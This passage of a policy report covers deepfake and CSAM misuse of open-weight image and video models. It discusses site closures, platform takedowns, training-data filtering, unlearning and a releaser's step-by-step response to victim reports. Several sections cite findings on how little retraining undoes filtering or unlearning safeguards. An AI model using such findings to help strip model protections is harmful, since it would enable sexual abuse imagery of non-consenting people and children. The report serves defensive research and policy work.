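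*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites an announcement from the chipmaker Nvidia that it will buy Hugging Face. If the sale goes through, Hugging Face may soon have far more money to spend on the problem, and it will find it hard to argue that it can't afford to test a few hundred popular Spaces.

### GitHub's experience with code

GitHub has dealt with deepfake tools since at least 2019, when it removed versions of the DeepNude code. Its problem is slightly different because it mainly hosts software. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that used one or more of the restricted image models, but only six stored the model files. They judged that just 15 of the 1,102 were built for a harmful purpose. Many of the others were general tools for generating images or training models, so deleting them all would hurt a lot of people who had done nothing wrong.

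Copies of the DeepNude code survived its removal. GitHub achieved more by putting a face-swapping project behind a login, because the project's leader cleaned up its pages to get the restriction lifted. GitHub could bargain with him because he wanted to attract users and contributors.

Hugging Face has similar options for a popular Space whose owner wants visitors. It could hide the Space from search until the owner adds a filter. Hiding files from search wouldn't work on someone who uploads hundreds of likeness models under meaningless names, because he already avoids search and has no reputation to protect. The host should delete his files and close his account.

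### Do closures reduce abuse or just move it?

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May 2025 after a company it depended on stopped providing service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), the best study of displacement, examined whether activity on three other forums then rose or fell.

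They couldn't simply compare posts before and after, because the forums might have been growing anyway. Instead they estimated how many deepfake posts each forum would have had without the two events, using its sections for ordinary pornography:

expected posts = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the numbers of weekly posts in the ordinary sections. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, and the researchers chose them so that the weighted total matched the number of posts in the deepfake section as closely as possible before the events. For example, if two ordinary sections have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and receive 1,000 and 500 posts in a later week, the expected number of posts in the deepfake section is 800. If it actually gets 1,500, the gap is 700.

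On the first forum, which the study doesn't name, the deepfake section averaged 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected. On the second, the section for AI-generated images gained about 103 posts a week, while the sections for fakes and celebrities showed no significant change. On the message board 4chan, the section for adult requests gained about 3,300 posts a week. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from that section and found that 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, often of girlfriends, colleagues or classmates.

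To check whether these gaps were due to chance, they repeated the calculation as if each ordinary section had been the one affected. On the first forum, the real gap stood out more than any of the 26 false ones, which would happen by chance about one time in 27. The 4chan result is weaker because there were only nine sections to compare it with.

So the closure and the new law didn't reduce activity on these forums. It is less clear whether they caused activity to move there from MrDeepfakes. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over its seven years, or about 134 a week. Even if every contributor had moved to the first forum and kept posting at that rate, they would explain less than a fifth of its gain. The rise there also began in March, before either event. Better AI tools may have driven much of the growth, and a comparison with ordinary pornography can't remove that effect. Cuevas and Horta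 Ribeiro also couldn't include people who left MrDeepfakes and didn't move to another site.

The law had also barely taken effect when the study's data ended. Websites didn't have to remove images within 48 hours until May 2026, eight months later.

In September 2025 Australia's eSafety regulator formally warned a British company that ran nudifiers, services that undress people in photographs, and advertised that they worked on "any girl". The company then withdrew from Australia, where its sites had been getting about 100,000 visits a month. eSafety's press release says the company ran three services, but the later briefing gives the number as two and says only that the company suspended "certain services". No one has reported where the visitors went. eSafety received 55 reports of digitally altered intimate images in roughly the second half of 2025, up from 25 a year earlier, but these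 numbers are too small to show whether the withdrawal helped.

| Action | What followed | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| OctoML drops Civitai, December 2023 | Civitai finds a possible replacement within days | How many abusive images the gap prevented |
| Civitai tightens its rules, April 2025 | Someone copies a large batch of its models to the archive the next day | How many people used those copies |
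| Civitai bans likeness models, May 2025 | Users put over 5,000 on Hugging Face by July | How many people stopped looking for them |
| MrDeepfakes closes, May 2025 | Deepfake posts rise on three other forums | Whether the total rose or fell |
| A nudifier leaves Australia, late 2025 | About 100,000 monthly visits lose their usual site | Where those visitors went |

The EU's ban on nudifiers is too recent for anyone to judge its effect. Large nudifiers that ignore it may stay accessible until an authority acts against them.

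Displacement looks convincing because, as the last column of the table shows, researchers can count a file that reappears or a post on another forum, but they can't count the people who give up. The re-uploaded Civitai models were harder to use. The page where people downloaded them no longer showed their names, and users needed a second website to find them. The models also no longer had Civitai's built-in generator, its paid bounties or a leaderboard for people who made celebrity models.

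Other companies can remove that inconvenience by offering the models through APIs, so customers don't have to download them. Wang and colleagues found two businesses offering 3,930 of the restricted models this way, more than a third of which came from the archive. Ending this API access would probably prevent more abuse than trying to remove every stored copy, because the customers don't run models themselves and the businesses can be identified, have bank accounts and have something to lose.

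Pressure through payments also has limits. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream processors withdrew. But Civitai kept its ban on likeness models, so the pressure still changed its rules.

In earlier research, some bans on online communities made people less active and less abusive on the site that imposed them, while others sent people to places with weaker rules. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum. The Civitai archivists saved models of celebrities and internet personalities because many people wanted them, so removing an adapter probably works better when it depicts a private person.

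### What hosts and releasers owe each other

Much of what went wrong between Civitai and Hugging Face happened because Civitai didn't share information it already had. Civitai knew which models it was about to delete, and Hugging Face was an obvious place to re-upload them. If Civitai had sent Hugging Face the models' hashes before its announcement, Hugging Face could have checked each file as it arrived. Civitai could also have switched off downloads when it announced the ban. Uploaders already had their own files, so the grace period mainly helped people who wanted to copy other people's.

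Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms share hashes and tell each other when they remove a model. This would be especially easy where one platform copies another's catalogue. Wang and colleagues found three sites, apart from the archive, holding 1,442 models that the sites labelled as copied from elsewhere. A site that imports models automatically can also check automatically whether the original is still up, and hide its copy for review if it isn't.

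A shared list of removed models should include more than hashes, because platforms have different rules. Civitai banned models of all real people, and the ones it deleted included two of Vladimir Putin that someone might want for satire. Hugging Face wouldn't necessarily have to remove those. Each entry should record which rule the model broke, whether a person reviewed it and whether the subject had complained, so that other hosts can make their own decisions. Without that information, one platform's mistake could lead every host to remove a harmless model.

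When a platform removes a model, it should tell the releaser of the base model. Of the restricted models that Wang and colleagues found, 92% had a named base model, so a platform could easily sort its removals by base model and regularly send each releaser a count with links. Three families of base models, one of them the early versions of Stable Diffusion, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total, so a few organisations would learn about most of the problem and could use the figures when planning their next models. In return, a releaser that finds an abusive derivative should send the host its exact address, its hash and the licence term it breaks, instead of a general complaint.

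Releasers and hosting platforms each need a contact whose identity the other has checked. When Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022, Runway disputed Stability AI's right to make the request. A host would have even less reason to act quickly on a request from an unknown sender. eSafety's work on individual images also shows how much contacts matter. It sent 567 complaint notifications in about six months, and 75% led to removal, mostly without a formal order. Many of the failures involved pornography sites that had no contact point or hid who hosted them.

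Hosts should look at accounts as well as files. Wang and colleagues found 14 developers who had each published more than 100 restricted models, and Transformer found that a few users had uploaded much of the Civitai collection to Hugging Face. Reviewing everything else these people have uploaded is more efficient than waiting for reports. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that platforms go further and require uploaders to show evidence of consent before hosting any model that depicts a person. This would put the burden of proving consent on the person who made the model, and would have stopped most of the re-uploads if Hugging Face had also checked what the unnamed files were.

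When a host removes a model, it should publish the reason. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that in 2023 Hugging Face took down several models that imitated the Chinese president's voice but left up similar ones of Joe Biden. A co-founder said that one of the Xi models violated another program's ban on political uses, and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own rules. Hugging Face had recently lost access to China, so outsiders wondered whether it was trying to please the government there. Two years later it was hosting thousands of models that reproduced the likenesses of women who hadn't consented either. A public record of decisions would have made both inconsistencies obvious and given the women a precedent to cite.

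Uploaders need a way to appeal, since any large clean-up will include mistakes. The classifier that Wang and colleagues used was fairly accurate, but when people checked a sample of its "harmful" labels, about one in eight was wrong. A host that relied on such labels to delete thousands of models would remove hundreds unfairly. A suspected likeness model should still stay hidden during the appeal, because people could otherwise make copies that the woman it depicts can't get back, whereas a wrongly accused uploader loses only a few days of downloads.

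## What should change in the next release?

If hosting platforms told Black Forest Labs how many abusive adapters people had made for Flux, the company could use the information to build its next model differently, but it couldn't correct the copies of Flux already on people's computers. Until release, a developer decides what a model learns, how to test it and whether to publish the weights.

Safeguards in the next model matter because people move to better models. The number of new likeness models on Civitai jumped in the month Flux appeared, so a better model without good safeguards gives abusers a better tool. Abusers can keep using an old model that does what they want, but its pictures look worse every year compared with those from newer models, and newcomers tend to start with whatever current guides recommend.

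### Ten open video models

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Max Kamachee, Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that video models are repeating the history of image models. They write that developers who train realistic video models without effectively filtering out explicit material, add too few safeguards and then publish the weights "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm".

They began with ten families of general-purpose video models on Hugging Face, all from 2024 or later and with more than 10,000 downloads in a month. They looked at over 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but few let them count anything. They settled on six Reddit forums (three of them for explicit material), Civitai, and an archive of Civitai's models. On each site they searched for the models' names and counted the results. They then compared each model's share of the explicit results with its share of the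 others:

ratio = share of explicit results / share of other results

The table gives each model's share of the explicit results, with the ratio in brackets. A ratio above 1 means the model appears more often among explicit results than expected from its general popularity.

| Model | Reddit posts | Derivatives on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% (2.54) | 62% (1.50) | 94% (1.04) |
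| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% (1.90) | 8% (0.89) | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% (0.70) | 16% (0.67) | 5% (1.48) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% (0.04) | 6% (2.33) | 1% (0.17) |
| Mochi 1 | 0.2% (0.05) | 0.7% (0.05) | No data |

Explicit use is concentrated in a few models. Alibaba's Wan and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion made up 86% of the explicit Reddit results, and Wan alone made up 62% of the explicit derivatives. The paper says people use the first four models in the table disproportionately for explicit content, but Wan is the only one for which all three measures support this, and its ratio for videos is barely above 1.

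The counts are also rough. Kamachee and colleagues used explicit content as a proxy for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because searching for real NCII raises ethical and legal problems. Some of the models are named after ordinary words, so a search for "mochi" can also return posts about rice cakes. A low ratio doesn't guarantee safety either. Grok's closed video tool scored 0.58 on Reddit in November 2025, weeks before people used Grok to make millions of sexualised images.

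### Did the developers' choices cause the misuse?

Kamachee and colleagues also checked what the ten developers reported about safeguards. None mentioned safeguards added after training, or a gradual release that would let them study misuse before publishing the weights. Alibaba wrote one sentence about filtering explicit images from Wan's training data. Only Nvidia, in its report on Cosmos, described tests for sexual content in any detail. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply, from the makers of CogVideoX, who said they had done some filtering and testing.

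Developers deserve criticism for reporting so little, but that doesn't explain why people misuse some models more than others. Mochi 1's developer reported no safeguards, yet the model hardly appeared among the explicit results. Stable Video Diffusion dominated the explicit forums even though two sections of its licence prohibit NCII. Wan came out worst overall, although Alibaba said it had filtered the model's data. Wan may have come out worst simply because it was the best free model. The claim in the paper's subtitle that company choices "predictably" shape misuse is too strong for the video data.

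The paper has better evidence from three generations of Stability AI's image models. The company trained Stable Diffusion 1.x on web images with little filtering. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it removed images that LAION's software had scored as adult content. It didn't say how it treated explicit images for SDXL, released in July 2023, but Kamachee and colleagues infer from how people used the model that the company included them again. They counted the derivatives on Civitai with explicit tags and gave the ratio of these to other derivatives. The third column is calculated from those two figures.

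| Model | Explicit derivatives | Other derivatives (calculated) | Explicit per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | about 76,000 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | about 930 | 20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | about 28,000 | 69 |

Version 2.x had about 200 times fewer explicit derivatives than 1.x. It also had about 80 times fewer derivatives of other kinds, so most of the difference reflects how few people used it at all. Relative to other derivatives, explicit ones were about 60% less common for 2.x than for 1.x. That is probably a fairer estimate of the filter's effect, although it may be too low, since some people abandoned 2.x because of the filter.

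### Why users rejected Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, defended the filter as a protection against child abuse. He wrote to users, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model", according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. A model that has learned both can combine them, so he had to remove one. Fortune (2022) reported that this explanation did not prevent accusations of censorship. One group that made explicit images planned to raise money for models without restrictions.

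The filter also made it harder for users who wanted nothing explicit to get good pictures of people. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", because it had mistaken many harmless pictures for adult content. Within weeks the company released version 2.1, trained further with a less aggressive filter, and reported better anatomy and hands.

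Some of the anger came from a change unrelated to the filter. Stability AI had replaced the text encoder, the part of the model that turns a prompt into numbers. The new encoder had been trained on far fewer pictures of celebrities and works by well-known artists, so prompts that had worked before stopped working. Many users assumed the company had removed those artists on purpose. This change makes it harder to tell how much the filter alone reduced the model's popularity or its misuse.

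Users didn't have to switch to the new model, because version 1.5 was still free, and it stayed popular for years. Stability AI could have avoided part of this by checking the filter's mistakes before release instead of after. A safer model has to be at least as good at making ordinary pictures of people, or users will keep using the unsafe one.

### What filtering changes

Anyone running a model on their own hardware can leave out an output filter. Training a model to refuse requests leaves the underlying ability in place. Filtering the training data is meant to stop the model from acquiring that ability at all, so an abuser would have to collect examples and train the model on them.

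A developer filters training data in four steps:

1. Choose what to remove, such as explicit images.
2. Define it precisely, including drawings and partly visible bodies.
3. Run software over every image and caption to find it.
4. Delete the matches and train the model from scratch on the rest.

Removing only child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from the training data isn't enough, for the reason Mostaque gave. Creţu and colleagues describe an early model whose developers removed every picture of a person. The model was safe but of little use because it couldn't draw people. The realistic options are to remove images of children or to remove sexual content. Creţu and colleagues studied removing images of children, partly because "sexually explicit conduct" is hard to define. But this doesn't protect adult victims. A releaser that wants to prevent both kinds of abuse should remove sexual content,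 as Stability AI did.

### Filtered text models

The most encouraging results come from text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. To filter the documents, they first searched for listed keywords and kept any document that contained fewer than two, which was over 90% of them. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest, about 8%. A gentler version sent some of those to a second program, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tests.

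The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models still did poorly on the biology questions after 10,000 training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments. Safeguards that other researchers had added after training failed more than ten times sooner. One quickly stopped working even when the new training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles.

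That resistance is still modest. The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors and used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues think the larger obstacle is getting good training material, since the biology dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also answer questions when someone put the missing information in the prompt.

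Explicit pictures of adults are free and plentiful, so someone who wants to restore a model's ability to draw nudes doesn't face that expense. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works best against precise knowledge found in a few documents, and poorly against general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Drawing a naked body is probably closer to a general tendency.

### Filtered image models

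Creţu and colleagues tested filtering on images, with much less encouraging results. They compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in pictures and captions. The best method found 94% of the children, but the 6% it missed would amount to millions in a dataset of billions. It also flagged 35% of the pictures without children, so on their test set it removed nearly two harmless pictures for each child it found.

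They then trained small models with the same design as Stable Diffusion 1.x on filtered and unfiltered data. Since testing for CSAM would be illegal, they tested whether the models could draw a child wearing glasses, another combination of two things that a model can learn separately. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The filtered models needed 9 or 12 attempts, depending on the dataset, to reach a 95% chance of producing the target image. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) estimates the extra effort at up to about 10 prompts. The filter did have some effect, since raters judged the children in the images to be at least six years older.

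Further training removed most of the filter's effect. After 16 minutes of training on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, one filtered model needed only one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed no more. The filter also made no significant difference when the team trained models to reproduce a particular child's appearance, although they tried this with only three child actors.

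Better detection of unwanted training images wouldn't solve the problem. To imitate a perfect filter, researchers chose a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training, so none of the model's training images showed it. No prompt they tried could produce the character. After they trained the model further on 200 pictures of it, 87 of 100 generated images showed the character wearing glasses.

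Filtering explicit images out of a base model's training data can hinder most people who misuse these tools, because they never train anything. If the base model can't draw explicit images, they have to find a derivative that can. Somebody will make one, but a hosting platform can refuse it, whereas it can't sensibly refuse a popular base model with the ability built in. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering offers "no protection to open-weight models", which is right about someone prepared to retrain a model. However, their study tested removing images of children from the training data, in models much smaller than commercial ones. It doesn't show how quickly a large model trained without nudity would learn to draw it, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* acknowledges that researchers don't yet fully understand how well filtered image models resist retraining.

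### Safeguards added after training

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, a technique known as unlearning. This takes much less compute than retraining from scratch, but Bengio and colleagues warn in their November 2025 update that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. They apply that figure to unlearning, not to all safeguards for open-weight models, and say that filtering the original data appears more robust. Casper helped write the update, *Deep Ignorance* and *Video Deepfake Abuse*, so the three aren't independent support for filtering.

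Newer unlearning methods may last longer. *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites a 2025 method by Abdalla and colleagues that kept image models from relearning explicit content for up to 2,500 training steps, while still letting them learn harmless subjects. Li and colleagues pursued the same aim in a 2026 paper. But 2,500 steps would take only about eight minutes at the speed of Creţu and colleagues, who ran 5,000 in 16 minutes.

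Unlearning works better alongside filtering the training data than as a replacement for it. When O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with a safeguard added after training, their models resisted a wider range of attacks than with either alone. None of the combinations withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information in the prompt.

### What current developers document

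Black Forest Labs documents more than the video developers do. Black Forest Labs (2026) says it removes several categories of nude and pornographic images before training its open models, and works with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known CSAM. It then trains the model further to suppress abuse through both written prompts and uploaded photographs. People who want to download the larger FLUX.2 model must share their contact details and accept its licence and use policy, according to the company's *FLUX.2-dev* page on Hugging Face.

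| | Training data | Tests before release | Control over derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | One sentence on filtering | None mentioned | Licence doesn't mention NCII |
| Cosmos (Nvidia) | No filtering of explicit images mentioned | Tests for sexual content and CSAM | Licence prohibits NCII |
| FLUX.2 (Black Forest Labs) | Filtered for nudity, pornography and known CSAM | Outside tests for CSAM and NCII, but not after fine-tuning | Licence prohibits NCII; company sends takedown requests |

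Outsiders still can't judge how well the filtering works. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) says that the company takes steps "to filter training data for harmful and illegal content", but doesn't say how much the filter removed or missed. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), which rates how open AI models are, found neither a data sheet nor a scientific paper for FLUX.2. Koltermann reports that Creţu has called on companies to test their safeguards against realistic attackers and publish the results.

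The most important missing test is of how the model behaves after someone fine-tunes it. None of the ten video developers reported such a test, nor did Black Forest Labs. A developer can lawfully run one for adult nudity, using licensed pictures of consenting adults and AI-generated faces. It should publish how much time and money it took to restore the model's ability to generate nudity, but not the method. Creţu and colleagues suggest that retraining a secure open model should take about as much effort as building one from scratch. No image model is known to come close to that standard, but even rough figures would let a developer check whether its next version is harder to misuse than the last.

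A developer can also offer the model through its own service before publishing the weights. It can then see what people try to make and fix weaknesses while it still controls every copy. Black Forest Labs launched FLUX 3.1 Image through its own app and API on 3 December 2026, according to Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026). A company that launches this way for commercial reasons can use the same period to look for abuse. A university group or a hobbyist may not be able to afford to run a public service.

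### What filtering costs

Even a well-made filter prevents some lawful uses. An artist who draws nudes, or an adult who makes explicit images with a partner's consent, would need a different model or a derivative. Those derivatives bring back some of the same risk, though a host can at least set conditions for them.

Filtering can also change pictures that have nothing to do with sex. Creţu and colleagues found that after they filtered out images of children, one of their two models had trouble drawing playgrounds, and both drew older women when asked for a mother. A more accurate filter fixed some of these problems but introduced new ones. A nudity filter could have similar effects on pictures of swimmers or breastfeeding mothers, so a developer should check ordinary pictures of people as carefully as it checks for abuse.

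The harder problem is that users can move to a less careful releaser. *Video Deepfake Abuse* addresses this with evidence from online piracy, where removing links to pirated copies from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, and there is no lawful version of a fake nude of a classmate. Still, the piracy evidence suggests that small obstacles change what casual users do, and many people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill.

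A releaser can't stop a rival from publishing an unfiltered model. But Wan alone accounted for most of the explicit video derivatives, so a better filter at one company could make a large difference as long as most people keep building on its model.

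## What should a releaser do, step by step, when a report arrives?

When a woman reports that someone has published a model adapter that reproduces her likeness, an employee of the developer has to read her message, know what they may lawfully do with it and contact the people who can act. Making the next model safer won't help her. Several organisations have published guidance on misuse after release, but much of it suits companies that still control their models.

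### What the published guidance recommends

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early attempt at a response process, borrows four stages from cybersecurity: prepare, monitor, act and review. It lists five kinds of correction, from blocking a user to shutting the model down. All five require control over access, and the paper warns that the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. An open releaser can still use the internal parts of the process, such as deciding in advance who may act and working out afterwards why earlier checks missed the problem.

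The non-profit Partnership on AI wrote a checklist specifically for models with public weights. The group's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) recommends that releasers watch public forums for misuse, give outsiders a secure way to report it, and have criteria for when to stop offering a model or change its licence. The checklist is the best fit for open releasers, but it sets no deadlines and doesn't cover what to tell a victim.

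The newest guidance, from November, is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026). They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight text models. The framework covers only general-purpose models close to the state of the art, so most likeness models fall outside it. If a released model proves unacceptably dangerous, they recommend "ecosystem-level responses" because nobody can reverse the release. They don't explain who should contact whom or settle who is responsible when someone modifies a model to cause harm.

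Thorn's Safety by Design is the only one of the four built on company pledges, and it covers only child sexual abuse. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) recommends cleaning training data, testing models within the law, and removing abusive models from platforms and search results. After the first year, *Safety by Design* (2025) added that companies releasing open weights should keep the safeguards they use for closed systems, including a way for users to report abuse. In December 2025, Thorn and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a protocol for developers and hosts that includes processes for responding to misuse.

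### What the signatories reported

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), the first annual progress report on the Safety by Design pledge, lists eleven companies that had made the pledge: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Black Forest Labs, Alibaba, Hugging Face and Runway weren't on the list, although McDowell (2026) writes in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that Runway's approach "closely aligns" with Thorn's principles.

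Civitai reported that in about a year it removed 258 models optimised to produce CSAM and blocked 380 attempts to upload one. It also took down 282 models it had found capable of producing CSAM, which may include some of the 258. Only 15 of the 282 came back with a safeguard added.

Invoke, which runs image models for customers, reported no removals and no blocked uploads. It checks uploads against Thorn's hash list of models known to be made for CSAM, but it gets no data from people who run its free software at home. Its report shows only that nobody uploaded a listed file to its online service.

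The companies supplied these figures themselves, and Thorn didn't audit them. Portnoff and Simpson list unmet commitments only for companies that agreed to such an analysis, so a company without a list hasn't necessarily done better. Mistral AI, which did agree, had not yet added a child-safety section to its model documentation or confirmed what Black Forest Labs, which supplies its image generation, does to prevent CSAM.

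Only Civitai and Invoke gave counts of models for the pledge to remove abusive ones. The figures show that a host can remove hundreds of models, but not what a developer like Stability AI does when a victim writes to it.

### A procedure

The steps below combine the guidance with what happened in earlier cases. Where no source is named, the reasoning is given instead.

1. **Publish a contact that someone reads.** Partnership on AI recommends a reporting channel, and the obvious place for it is the model's page, where a victim who knows only the model's name will look. The form should ask for the address of the abusive file and whether the person shown is under 18, and tell people not to attach images. O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend deciding beforehand who has authority to act, which should include a deputy for holidays.

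2. **Reply within one working day.** The reply should give a case number and a date for the next update. It should also link to the reporting form of the host, which can remove the file.

3. **Sort the report by urgency and by cause.** Reports involving children come first, then those about an identifiable adult whose file is still online. The cause may be the base model, a derivative or a demo such as a Space. If the official model undresses people in photographs without any modification, the base model is at fault. If the abuse depends on an adapter that supplies a person's face, the adapter is the main problem. A demo is at fault if it offers an ordinary model without a filter.

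4. **Refer suspected CSAM to a hotline without copying or testing it.** In the UK, developers can't lawfully check a report by generating an image, as AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains. Staff should send the hotline the web address and leave the file alone. Thorn also wants such reports to include the model and prompts, if known, and whether the image is AI-generated, altered or unaltered. However, American law requires some online services to preserve material they report, and Thorn advises companies to ask a lawyer whether this applies to them. They should do so before the first report arrives.

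5. **Send the host a notice it can act on.** Besides the file's address and hash, the notice should name the licence term it breaks. Partnership on AI notes that usually only the rightsholder or its agent can enforce a licence, so this part of the complaint has to come from the releaser. It also suggests that hosts list the licences they consider specific enough to act on.

6. **Decide what to do with the official copy, and record why.** The releaser can leave it up, restrict downloads, replace it or withdraw it, depending mainly on whether the unmodified model can cause the harm by itself.

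7. **Publish an advisory if an official version is at fault.** The advisory should name every affected version, warn that derivatives may have the same fault and point to a replacement. O'Brien, Ee and Williams want companies to notify customers directly, but an open releaser doesn't know who most of its users are. Tse and colleagues point out that a corrected model helps only if the developers who built on the old one adopt it, so they have to hear about it somehow.

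8. **Check again after a month and publish totals.** The releaser should look for new copies of the file and count reports, reply times and removals. Partnership on AI suggests that hosts, not releasers, should publish transparency reports on downloaded models. But a releaser can easily count the reports it received and how long it took to answer.

### One report, day by day

Consider again the woman whose former colleague trained an adapter on 20 of her pictures. The dates and events here are invented.

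| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 11 January 2027 | She sends the base model's developer a link to the adapter and says she never agreed to it. An automatic reply gives her a case number and the host's reporting form. |
| Tuesday 12 January | An employee reads the adapter's page without running the file. The page names the company's model as the base, and a Space also loads the adapter. The employee replies to her, marks the case urgent and sends the host a notice covering both. |
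| Thursday 14 January | The host hides the adapter but overlooks the Space. The developer writes to its named contact there, and the Space goes offline that afternoon. |
| Monday 18 January | The developer decides to leave the base model up and records the reason. It tells her what the host has done, and that nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded. |
| Thursday 11 February | A search for the file's hash finds a copy under a meaningless name. The host removes it the next day. |
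| April | The developer's quarterly totals include one report, a first personal reply after one day, removal after three days and one re-upload. |

The developer doesn't publish an advisory about this adapter, because its own model isn't at fault and a public notice could lead people to pictures of her.

The procedure is weakest on the Thursday, when it depends entirely on the host. If the host ignores both notices, the developer can give the woman copies, which she could show a regulator or a court as evidence that the host knew.

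The decision on 18 January would be harder if this were the fortieth such report in a year. After closing forty such cases, the releaser would have reason to investigate why the model reproduces faces so easily and to use the findings in the next release.

If the woman had instead complained that the official model turned her holiday photograph into a nude, the developer could lawfully test this with an AI-generated picture of an adult. If the model turned that picture into a nude too, the developer should replace or withdraw the official copy and publish an advisory.

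If she were 15, the employee shouldn't open the adapter's page. The releaser should send the page's address to a hotline as soon as someone reads her message, and tell the host that a child is involved.

### What to expect from a student and from a company

A student who publishes models as a hobby can't answer reports every day or hire a lawyer. The table lists the minimum it is fair to expect from someone working alone and from a company with a legal team.

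| Step | Solo developer | Company with a legal team |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | An email address on the model's page, checked twice a week | A staffed inbox, checked at weekends too for reports about children |
| First reply | Automatic, with links to the host's form and a hotline | From a person, within one working day |
| Sorting | Check whether the file is their own or someone else's | Identify the cause, and test lawfully if the base model may be at fault |
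| Suspected CSAM | Send the address to a hotline on the day they read the report | The same, with any duty to preserve evidence settled in advance |
| Notice to host | Forward the complaint and confirm the base model | Send a full notice and follow it up |
| Official copy | Delete their own model if it depicts someone who hasn't consented | Apply written criteria, with a named person who decides |
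| Advisory | A dated note on the model's page | The same, plus messages to hosts and known users |
| Follow-up | Check that the reported file has gone | Search for copies after a month and publish totals |

The steps in the student's column would take perhaps an hour per report and require no specialist knowledge. That is a reasonable amount of work to expect from someone who publishes a model that strangers can build on.

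A releaser's duties shouldn't depend only on the size of its staff, because one person can publish a model that a million people download. Someone in that position should do more than the minimum or find a larger organisation to take over handling reports. If they can do neither and complaints are piling up, they should stop offering the model. A small team also has no excuse for leaving up an abusive adapter it made itself, since deleting the file takes a minute.

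### When the misuse is a cyberattack

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models. Suppose a hospital's investigators find that an attacker used the official, unmodified version of a popular text model with an ordinary program for running AI agents, and they write to the model's developer.

The contact and the prompt reply are as useful for cyberattacks as for images. Referral is easier, because attack logs aren't illegal to keep and the developer can test whether its model performs the same attack. The developer would contact a national cybersecurity agency instead of a child-safety hotline. O'Brien, Ee and Williams give the example of CISA, the American agency that often coordinates with companies during such incidents.

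The procedure becomes difficult when the developer looks for the cause, because nobody made an abusive derivative, and the model's skill at finding weaknesses in software is the same skill that defenders use to fix them. A host could remove only the base model. Withdrawing it would inconvenience hospitals and companies that rely on it for security, while the attacker would still have a copy. Tse and colleagues count this defensive use among the main benefits of open weights, because defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own machines.

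Notices still work in two situations. In the first, somebody has removed the model's safeguards and shared the result. Tse and colleagues warn that a single skilled team can do this, after which much less skilled people can download the unsafe version. A host can delete that version as it would delete an abusive adapter. In the second, the attacker rents the model from a company that runs it online. Partnership on AI says such companies should monitor use directly, so the developer can send them the attack pattern and ask them to close the account.

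An advisory may help more here than it does with images, because defenders who know which attacks a model can carry out can fix their systems accordingly. Measuring the result is harder, because there is no file to search for and an attack's traces may not show which model produced it. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers watch for abuse on comparable hosted systems and infer from it what people do with downloaded copies. This gives some warning but will miss attackers who choose open weights to avoid monitoring.

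Developers of text models have so few options after release that they have to do more before it. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, a model with strong coding and cyber abilities that it announced in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model before Z.AI widened access and offered an API. Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This approach is sensible, and image developers could copy it, but this account comes from a framework that Z.AI helped to write. Tse and colleagues don't say what the testers found or whether Z.AI changed the model as a result, and they don't describe any correction after the weights were published.

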